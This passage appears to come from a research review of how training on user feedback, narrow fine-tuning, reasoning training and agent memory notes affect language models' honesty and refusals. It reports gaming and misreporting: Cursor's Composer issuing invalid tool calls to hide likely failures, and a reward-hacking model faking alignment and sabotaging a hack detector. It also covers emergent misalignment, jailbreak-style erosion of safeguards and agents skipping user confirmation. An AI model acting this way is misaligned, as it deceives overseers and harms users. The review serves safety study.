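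Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that models will become more sycophantic if the people who wrote the prompts rate the answers than if independent people do. People may prefer answers that match their own beliefs, and when they rate answers to their own prompts, any false belief in the prompt is probably theirs. If this is right, thumbs-up votes from ChatGPT users are especially prone to the problem, because those users are rating answers to their own prompts. The conjecture has not yet been tested.

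### Competing for an audience

Users' approval can also favour falsehoods that have nothing to do with their own beliefs. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with about 8 billion weights each, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the model then trained on the one most of them preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

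The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original minus 50 per cent, in percentage points. Another model, GPT-4o, judged what share of messages contained each harm.

| Task | Model | Gain | False or misleading claims | Other harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% | |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | Populism: 26.7% → 29.9% |
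| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% | Populism: 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | Encouraging harmful behaviour: 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% | Encouraging harmful behaviour: 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten comparisons, but most of the increases were small. On the test set of 1,024 products, Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. The increase in Qwen's false social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is too large to be chance. Llama wrote fewer false posts even as its audience liked its posts more, so pleasing an audience doesn't always require more false claims.

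The paper's summary makes the trade-off look neater than its tables do. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training methods. It also pairs Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation. Only the social media figures, a 7.5 per cent gain and a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, come from one model trained with one method.

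In one check, human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), so the gain in persuasiveness extended beyond simulated buyers. The simulated buyers chose from the pitches alone, so an invented detail, such as a silicone watch case when the product description mentioned no silicone, could only help. Real customers can return a product, and a developer who trained on returns as well as sales would have a signal that penalises at least some false claims.

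### What people do with the code

The makers of Cursor, a coding tool, use this more demanding kind of signal. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrains its coding model, Composer, on its users' behaviour. The company collects billions of tokens from use of the current version, converts people's reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It then runs its own tests for any loss of ability and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

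Reinforcement learning works best on examples produced by the model being trained, and with a short training cycle the data nearly always come from that model. Using data from real users also means the company doesn't have to simulate people, which is much harder than simulating a computer.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. A kept edit is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up, because the user has to go on working with the code. But users also keep code with security flaws if it appears to work.

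Composer learned at least two ways to earn reward without doing better work. To read a file or run a command, it has to issue a tool call in the correct format. The company at first discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training data. The company fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

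In the other case, part of the reward depended on the code that Composer wrote, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of attempting a risky change. Questions are useful when a request is unclear, but nothing in the reward limited how often the model asked them, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. The company noticed this in its monitoring data and changed the reward.

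Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users than in simulation, but also harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and will react badly to cheating, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report".

The company's examples only partly support this argument. People whose tasks ended in a broken tool call were presumably unhappy, but the company had discarded those examples, so their reactions could not affect the training. A chart of editing rates revealed the problem of needless questions. Users can expose cheating only if they notice it and the training system records their reaction. They can't expose a false statement that they believe, such as the confirmation of a failed booking, and they have no reason to object to code that helps them harm someone else.

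Cursor's account says that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but both hacks occurred because the reward didn't. The account mentions no test of honesty or refusal among the checks before each release.

### From tricks to a general strategy

Developers can repair hacks like Composer's one at a time. The problem is harder if a model learns a general strategy of working out what will be rewarded and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this strategy in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They took versions from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more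 often.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) suggests a mathematical explanation for this. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, a related essay, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough.

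Suppose a model receives 10,000 updates spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. Training can reinforce a habit that helps with only one kind up to 1,000 times, and a strategy that helps with all of them up to 10,000 times. With 1,000 kinds of task, training can reinforce the narrow habit only 10 times, but it can still reinforce the general strategy 10,000 times.

User data are about as varied as training data can be, and this variety is useful. Jin and colleagues got better results from training on data from 1,268 users than from training on the same amount of data from 10 users. If the prediction holds for user feedback, the same variety would favour a model that tries to infer what each user will approve of. Nobody has yet shown this with real votes, since the o3 experiment did not use them.

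### What people write next

Most users never vote on answers, but many reply to them. In over a million ChatGPT conversations, Jin and colleagues found that 26.5 per cent of users' messages repeated or refined a request with some feedback on the answer, while only 1.25 per cent expressed satisfaction. Users who reply can also explain what was wrong with the answer, which they can't do with a thumbs-down.

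Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on these replies by self-distillation, in which a model serves as its own teacher. The model first computes the probability of each token in its answer as usual. It then does so again with the user's next message added to the prompt as a hint. The training signal for each token is

A = log p(token, with the hint) − log p(token, without it)

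Tokens with a positive A become more probable in future answers, and tokens with a negative A less probable. For example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Given the complaint, the model assigns a lower probability to the words after YES. If the probability of one of them falls from 0.6 to 0.1, its A is −1.8. Self-distillation can therefore separate the good and bad parts of an answer, which a vote cannot do because a thumbs-down counts against the whole answer, including the YES. When the user's next message is about something else, A stays close to zero and the model hardly changes.

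The researchers trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on 14,000 conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and the model also improved slightly at following instructions, mathematics and coding. With randomly chosen conversations, the AlpacaEval score rose only to 50.7, and mathematics and coding became slightly worse. Training a smaller Qwen model to imitate the answers in the selected data instead cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, partly because older and weaker models had written those answers.

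Self-distillation can also turn a weakness that appears only when users insist into the model's normal behaviour. Suppose the model refuses a harmful request and the user replies, "Stop lecturing me and answer." If the model would give in after reading this, the words of the refusal get a negative A, and training makes the model less likely to refuse in the first place. If it would still refuse, training barely weakens the refusal. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot tell benign feedback from hostile feedback. They suggest adding principles to the hint to guide how the model interprets it, but they did not test this.

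Pressure from users can also improve a model. In one experiment, a simulated user disliked empty praise, and the model learned to leave it out.

Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, then trained it on the rewrites. To check whether the complaints helped, they compared this with training on new answers that the model wrote without seeing them. Training on the rewrites gave a score of 52.0 on their test of users' preferences, against 46.3 for the new answers. They also simulated users who pointed out where a mathematical solution went wrong but did not correct it. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent.

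### Are the corrections any good?

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reached a less favourable conclusion. It used GPT-4o-mini to improve older models' answers that had drawn complaints, working either with the complaint or from the original request alone. A reward model preferred the answer written with the complaint only 48 per cent of the time when given the complaint, and 19 per cent when not. Training gave mixed results. Vicuna, a small model, scored 6.86 on a set of short questions when trained on answers written with the complaints, and 6.38 when trained on answers written without them. On longer and harder requests, it scored 23.4 and 28.0 respectively.

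Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that LLM judges miss the value of user feedback. They introduced a known error into good answers, such as a reversed condition in a computer program. One model then revised each answer with and without a user's comment about the error, and another model judged the results.

| Model making the revision | Data | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
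|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Inserted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Small | Inserted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Large | Real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Small | Real conversations | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then looked at cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem. For the real conversations, a judge comparing the two revisions chose the fixed one 34 per cent of the time for the large model and 54 per cent for the small one. This could partly explain the earlier disappointing result, which also relied on automatic judges.

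The evidence from inserted errors is stronger than the evidence from real conversations, because the researchers knew that the inserted errors were errors. In the real conversations, "fixed" meant that the revision did what the user had asked, so a model that gave in to a user who wrongly called a correct answer false would count as having fixed a problem. Human checks also agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts. The researchers did remove feedback that reflected only one person's wishes, such as a request to make a recipe vegan. That left 47.9 per cent of the feedback, so about half of what users ask for in their replies may not belong in a model that serves everyone.

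*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that people tended to praise a model for not refusing an improper request, and that some praised it to encourage further harmful answers. Refusals made up under 3 per cent of responses and were about equally common before praise and before complaints, so most complaints are about ordinary failures. A developer could learn from complaints while treating praise with more suspicion.

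### What the "alignment" tests measured

Kleine Buening and colleagues report improvements in "alignment", and Jin and colleagues report "stronger alignment", but both use the word mainly to mean giving people answers they prefer.

| Work | Main tests | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, IFEval, MMLU-Pro | Preferred answers, instruction-following, knowledge |
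| Jin and colleagues | Simulated user ratings, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, four reasoning tests | Personal preference, preferred answers, reasoning |
| *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* | MT-Bench, WildBench | Answer quality as rated by a language model |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard ask a language model which of two answers is better. Such a judge may penalise an obvious falsehood, but the score does not separate honesty from style or completeness. Jin and colleagues' main test measures preference more directly, by asking the judge to simulate how a particular user would rate the answer. In a separate comparison, ten people preferred the answers of the model trained on rewrites to those of the original 72.6 per cent of the time. This confirms the gain in preference but adds no evidence about honesty.

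Kleine Buening and colleagues ran one test related to honesty. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the model chose the true answer 36.6 per cent of the time before training and 36.5 per cent afterwards. This is weak evidence that the training did not give the model many false beliefs, but it doesn't show whether the model would still contradict a user who held one. None of these tests measured whether the trained models still refused harmful requests, even though some users in the same kind of data had praised models for complying with them.

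## How harmless or narrow training data weaken safeguards

A model might become less willing to refuse harmful requests even if its developer removes every training conversation in which a user asked for something harmful or praised the model for providing it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* with two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2. They trained the models on collections of everyday requests and helpful answers, then tested them on 330 harmful instructions covering uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that received the worst grade.

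| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | LLaVA-Instruct (requests about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

The models went through each dataset only once. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally weakened safeguards more. Requests involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected, so the average across all categories understates the problem for some of them. Mixing 250 examples of refusals into the Alpaca data cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent, but using 1,000 examples gave a similar rate of 22.1 per cent. Qi and colleagues did not measure whether the training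 made the models more skilled.

### Newer models

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both safety and general ability. The study trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion) on Alpaca, either by changing all the weights or by LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Each cell gives the result before training, after 100 examples and after 5,000.

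| Model | Training | Attack success rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | All weights | 6.2% → 75.4% → 71.2% | 68.6% → 55.0% → 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | LoRA | 6.2% → 2.4% → 44.8% | 68.6% → 68.2% → 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | All weights | 7.3% → 63.6% → 57.9% | 74.3% → 69.7% → 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | LoRA | 7.3% → 4.5% → 9.1% | 74.3% → 74.2% → 71.7% |

Llama lost nearly 14 points on MMLU after 100 examples, and after 5,000 it scored barely better than guessing, though Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as limited compared with the loss of safety. Nobody would release that model, so the LoRA results are closer to a realistic update. After 5,000 examples with LoRA, Llama had kept most of its knowledge and improved at yes-or-no questions about a passage, from 83.7 to 86.2 per cent, but its attack success rate had risen to 44.8 per cent. Qwen's rate hardly changed with the same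 training.

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found much less damage from ordinary data. They trained three models, including the same Llama 3.1, on a cleaned version of Alpaca. On three sets of harmful requests, the average harmfulness of the answers stayed between 1.00 and 1.69 on a five-point scale, close to where the models had started. The training method probably explains much of the disagreement. In one of their experiments, Llama 3.1 scored 1.01 before LoRA training on 100 ordinary examples and 1.00 after it, which agrees with Guo and colleagues' LoRA result for the same number of examples. Harmless data can therefore weaken refusals badly, but it often doesn't when the training is gentle and uses few examples.

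The effect also depends on what the model learns from the examples. Wang and colleagues wrote harmless requests that a model tended to refuse and paired them with ordinary helpful answers. A content filter flagged none of these examples, but training on them raised Llama 3.1's harmfulness score on one test set to 2.82, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary data. The model had learned to answer harmless requests it would have refused, and this behavior carried over to harmful ones. The behavior carried over much less when the model could learn a narrow exception instead.

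Interaction data contain similar examples. When a user complains about a needless refusal and the developer trains on a helpful answer, the training also replaces a refusal with compliance. Wang and colleagues designed their examples to have a strong effect, so naturally occurring ones may do less harm. But a developer who uses complaints to reduce over-refusal should expect the model to lose some justified refusals too, and test for it.

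How much fine-tuning weakens safeguards also depends on the task. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, taught a Llama 2 model to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it separately on three harmless tasks. The attack success rate was 66.0 per cent after training on maths problems, 46.4 per cent after Python programming, and 6.2 per cent after classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

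### Training models to reason

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared such models with the models they were trained from. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 per cent of 313 harmful requests. After training on maths, science or code, the models gave harmful answers to between 60 and 95 per cent. The threshold for harm was fairly low, 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so these figures include some mildly harmful answers.

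In many of the failures, the model's reasoning contained an excuse the user had never offered. When asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model supposed the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and then gave instructions. Such excuses accompanied 20 to 60 per cent of the harmful answers, depending on the model. Yong and Bach did not find phrases typical of these excuses in the training data of s1.1, one of the affected models, so it had not simply copied them.

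In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning avoids this damage when a program can check the answers. In their tests, the share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning on maths or code, but rose by 24.8 points in models that had learned by imitating written solutions.

The average looks more reassuring than it should because it includes models that were very unsafe to begin with. On the largest test, of 1,000 harmful prompts, one maths model's share of harmful answers fell from 62.6 to 38.0 per cent, but that of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which started out much safer, rose from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent. Two models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by imitation reached 27.5 and 50.3 per cent. Reinforcement learning did much less damage than imitation here, although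 the training data also differed. Yong and Bach found high attack success rates even in some models whose reasoning training used only reinforcement learning.

Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for expecting safety to survive. They bound the change in safety using the same kind of covariance that Shapira and colleagues used for sycophancy. If correct answers to a prompt are no more or less likely to be safe than incorrect ones, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. But the proof treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't cover cases where training on a maths problem changes the answer to a request for malware. This can happen because the model uses the same weights for both.

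### When good examples have a cost

In the earlier hypothetical update, the 70 good examples left the values score unchanged. Suppose instead that each one lowers it by 0.05 points.

| What the developer does | Change in skill | Change in values |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all 100 examples | +94 | −18.5 |
| Uses the imperfect filter | +67.8 | −6.15 |
| Drops all 30 bad examples | +70 | −3.5 |
| Also drops half the good ones | +35 | −1.75 |

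Filtering still removes most of the harm. A bad example lowers the values score by 0.625 points for each point of skill it adds, while a good one lowers it by only 0.05. But even a perfect filter leaves a 3.5-point drop, which comes from the good examples. The developer can reduce that drop only by having the model learn less, adding examples that raise the values score, or changing how the model learns.

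The example probably makes the problem look more gradual than it is. When Guo and colleagues trained all of Llama's weights, the attack success rate was already 75.4 per cent after 100 examples and no higher after 5,000. In a case like that, dropping half the good examples would sacrifice much of the skill for very little extra safety.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

An update can damage dispositions other than refusal. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial coding tasks in which a user asked for help and the assistant replied with insecure code, without warning the user about the flaw. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on similar tasks, as the researchers expected. But it also sometimes answered unrelated questions by praising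 Nazi ideology, recommending violence or asserting that AI should enslave humans.

This broad misbehaviour after narrow training is called emergent misalignment. On a set of questions that Betley and colleagues selected, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time after the training and never before it. The newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50 per cent of the time, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. These rates don't predict how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use. Misaligned answers became more common when the researchers asked for replies in a code format, which made the questions more like the training data.

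Three controls narrow down the cause:

| Training data | Result |
|---|---|
| Secure code for similar tasks | No comparable misalignment |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Compliance, but without the same broad misbehaviour |
| The same insecure code, openly requested for a purpose such as teaching | No comparable misalignment |

In the last control, the assistant's answers were identical to those in the main experiment, so the code alone can't explain the difference. Betley and colleagues propose that the intention implied by the answers matters. Secretly giving a user unsafe code suggests malice or indifference, while supplying it for a security class does not.

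The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. A release test that measured only refusal could therefore pass a model that gives malicious advice to people who ask innocent questions. Stopping training early wasn't a full solution either, because in a Qwen model the insecure-code runs began to show more misalignment than the secure-code runs after about 40 steps, while performance on the coding task was still improving.

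Other researchers have produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports, with misalignment rates of up to 40 per cent. Most of this training data was at least partly artificial. In one experiment with incorrect answers written by people, the model became broadly misaligned but also often incoherent. It is therefore uncertain how much misalignment ordinary user data would cause. Coding assistants do collect insecure code that users accepted without noticing the flaw, but it is mixed with a great deal of sound code.

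Inspecting the data may not reveal the danger. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 or 911, but training another model on the rest could still make it misaligned. The study also found that such traits passed between models with the same starting point but not between unrelated ones. Developers who retrain a model on its own past answers could therefore pass on traits in this way.

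### Learning to cheat

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) found that a behaviour the model learned through reward spread in a similar way. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. They chose tasks on which the cheats would work. One cheat was to make the test program exit early and report success.

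As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways that had earned no reward. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. Further safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in some agent tasks.

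Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the spread, even though the model kept cheating. Similarly, in the insecure-code control, stating an innocent purpose made the same answers harmless.

The researchers made cheating easy to learn, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would spread in normal training. But Cursor's coding model found its reward hacks without instructions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) suggests that small hacks can teach a model the general lesson that satisfying the evaluator is a different and often easier problem than doing the task. If so, a hack that does users little harm could still be worth removing before the next round of training.

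### Junk posts

A model's skill and values can change in the same direction. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued training four language models on junk posts from Twitter/X. They used two definitions of junk, one covering short and very popular posts and the other covering posts with sensational or shallow content. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal amount of text from other posts.

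Training on the junk made the models worse at reasoning and at handling long documents. In one series of tests, as the share of short, popular posts rose from zero to 100 per cent, scores fell from over 70 to 57 per cent on a set of science questions and from over 80 to 52 per cent on a long-document task. The models often skipped steps in their reasoning. They also became less safe and scored higher on questionnaires for narcissism and psychopathy, which here measure only how a model answers. Later training on instructions and clean text repaired part of the damage.

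These posts would lower both scores in the worked example, so a developer loses nothing by dropping them, but they are hard to recognise. A post's popularity predicted the damage better than its length did, which is a reason not to use engagement to decide which user data are valuable.

### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for these results, and each makes different predictions.

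| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| New training makes the model forget its safety training | Repeating safety examples prevents the damage, and a model without safety training has nothing to lose |
| Safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of a reply | Supplying the opening of a refusal restores safe behaviour |
| Task and safety updates share directions in the network | Examples whose gradients conflict less with safety do less damage |
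| The model learns to write like the kind of character who would produce the data | The same answers have different effects when their apparent purpose changes |

Forgetting explains part of the loss of refusals. When Alssum and colleagues mixed stored safety examples into the maths training, the best-balanced method cut the attack success rate from 66.0 to 0.5 per cent and lowered accuracy on the maths problems from 24.8 to 22.0 per cent. But the model seems to keep most of what it needs to refuse. After 100 harmless examples had raised a model's attack success rate to its peak, Guo and colleagues brought it back to zero with just 10 safety examples. A zero rate could also come from refusing too much, however, and the main checks on side effects tested knowledge and reading, not excessive refusal.

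Yong and Bach found evidence that their reasoning models could still identify harmful requests. In over 85 per cent of the cases with an invented excuse, the model's reasoning correctly described the request as harmful or illegal before the model complied. The models also classified 95 to 99 per cent of the harmful requests as unsafe, but this is weaker evidence because every request in the test was harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100 per cent.

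Guo and colleagues tested something close to the first-token explanation by making replies begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". For one fine-tuned Llama model, this cut the attack success rate from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent without changing the weights. For another, which had received less safety training beforehand, it cut the rate only from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent. The opening therefore has a large effect, but some models still give a harmful answer after apologising. The first-token explanation also fits the reasoning models poorly, because many of them recognised the harm at first and complied later.

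In another experiment, they copied the last layer's internal state at the first token from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9 per cent of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model computes its next token directly from that state, so copying it would restore the refusal almost wherever the damage was. A more useful finding is that signs of refusal still built up in the middle layers of the damaged model, where a stronger tendency to comply overtook them.

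The idea of shared directions is partly true by definition, because under the first-order formula a small update can lower the refusal score only if its gradient overlaps with the gradient for refusal. The disputed claim is that a few strongly conflicting examples cause most of the damage. Guo and colleagues compared 100 random Alpaca examples with the 100 whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. Training on the random examples raised Llama's attack success rate to 76.2 per cent, while training on the selected ones raised it to 52.7 per cent. With a second selection method, the advantage over random examples was smaller and in one case reversed.

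None of these three explanations accounts well for emergent misalignment. Giordani (2025) argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that training on insecure code weakens earlier safety training, so the original model's behaviour returns. In one example, the original Qwen model and the one trained on insecure code both gave a violent sentence a much higher probability than the safety-trained version did. But Betley and colleagues also trained the original model, which had received no safety training, on insecure code, and it became misaligned too, which counts against lost safety training as the whole explanation. The test was awkward because this model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to place their questions inside a web program.

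The control with an openly stated purpose favours the last explanation, since the answers were the same and only their apparent motive differed. Giordani found that the two versions of the data also produced different gradients, often pointing in opposite directions. The opposition may be partly an artefact of centring the gradients before he compared them. If he subtracted the average of both datasets, any two distinct groups would appear to point away from each other. The finding that the gradients differ is more reliable, and it fits the idea that the model learns from the purpose as well as the code.

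OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a tool to break GPT-4o's internal activity into many separate features, and compared them before and after training on bad advice. Several became more active. The most influential of these responded strongly, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing this feature's activity in a normal model led to misaligned answers, and suppressing it in a misaligned model improved the answers.

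Changing the feature directly gives better evidence of a cause than comparing probabilities or gradients. The result also suggests why the damage can be broad and easy to reverse. If training on bad advice mainly strengthens a character that the model could already imitate, a small amount of data can affect answers on every subject, and a small amount of good data can weaken that character again. In OpenAI's experiments, a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

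## Agents that learn through memory while their weights stay fixed

Training on harmless data can weaken refusals because one set of weights handles every kind of request. An agent can avoid changing those weights by learning through notes. When it finishes a task, a language model reads the record of what the agent did and writes a short lesson, which the system stores outside the model. When a new task x arrives, the system finds the notes that seem most relevant, M(x), and adds them to the prompt. The agent's response is then

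y = π([x; M(x)])

where π is the language model and the square brackets mean that it reads the task and the notes as one text. The notes accumulate and the agent gets better at its work, but π never changes.

An agent that learns through memory stores new skills in notes that a developer can delete, separate from the trained values in its weights. The notes can still affect whether the agent refuses a request, because users interact with the model and its notes together and a model's refusals depend on everything in its prompt. Only tests of the whole agent, including its notes, can show whether it still acts on its trained values.

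### Harmless notes and harmful requests

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such tests with two memory systems in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable procedures from a fixed set of past tasks. ReasoningBank keeps adding notes while the agent works, drawing on both failures and successes. With both systems, the agent received the three most relevant notes at each step. It learned only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and then faced harmful requests from separate tests. The table gives the attack success rate before and after the agents received notes from Agent Workflow Memory. BrowserART and Agent-SafetyBench cover the web, and SafeAgentBench covers the household.

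| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% → 76.0% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0% → 73.0% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
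| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons. Some individual rises could be chance, since BrowserART has only 100 tasks and Claude's increase there amounts to six of them, but chance is a poor explanation for all 21. With ReasoningBank, the rates rose early and stayed higher without escalating. Qwen3-32B's rate on Agent-SafetyBench went from about 52 to just over 55 per cent over more than 800 steps of learning.

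One household request was to turn on a candle and put it in a cabinet. The agent retrieved notes with advice to activate key components, pick objects up and place them where the task required, and break a task into steps. It explained why each note was relevant, then planned to light the candle and shut it in the cabinet. The notes were accurate but included nothing about fire.

### Why the notes have this effect

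A longer prompt can itself make a model less careful, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control. They replaced the notes with padding by having GPT-4o expand the agent's standing instructions until the prompt was as long as before. On BrowserART, GPT-4o's attack success rate was 37 per cent at the start, 51 per cent with notes from ReasoningBank and 38 per cent with the padding. Claude's rates in the same conditions were 17, 22 and 17 per cent. The household results were similar, and Claude was slightly safer there with the padding than at the start.

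Length alone therefore doesn't explain the damage. The control shows less clearly what does, because the padding was not neutral. GPT-4o was told to add clarifications and constraints while preserving the safety requirements, which might have kept the agents careful. In the household examples, the text introducing the notes also included an instruction to discuss each one "and then take action". The padded prompt had no such instruction, so that difference may have caused some of the damage. A better comparison would have used notes of the same length on irrelevant subjects, with the same introduction.

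Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop in safety to the notes, which come from completed tasks and describe how to act but never when to hold back. Retrieving more notes made the agents less safe, which fits this explanation. Most of the cases in which the notes turned a safe response into an unsafe one fit it too. Annotators usually attributed these cases to either a general procedure, such as opening something and putting an object inside, or an action that is dangerous only in some settings, such as lighting a flame.

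But in 18 to 39 per cent of the household cases, depending on the model, the notes had mainly helped the agent produce a plan in the correct format. Without them, it had failed at the harmful task because it lacked the skill. These cases raise the attack success rate and are a loss of safety for the person at risk, but the agent may have been just as willing to do the task before. Some of the rise therefore comes from ordinary learning that also helps with harmful tasks.

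Adding examples of refusal to notes that lack them is an obvious remedy, but it can make agents less useful. Zhao and colleagues let agents learn from 50 harmful tasks alongside harmless ones, and controlled what the notes about the harmful tasks recorded. When the notes recorded only successful execution, the attack success rate kept rising. Notes about refusals held it down, even when the memory also contained executed harmful tasks. But they also made the agents complete fewer harmless tasks, apparently because the agents refused too often. Agents can apply either kind of note to requests it doesn't fit.

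### Newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in that study. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In one experiment, a simulated user asked an agent to do a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and told it to stop asking for confirmation. The agent wrote a note about the session. In a new session, it was given a high-stakes task where reading the files would reveal a reason to check with the user first. The table shows how often the Claude models went ahead without asking on 100 such tasks from areas of everyday life like housing, education and immigration.

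| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | The agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
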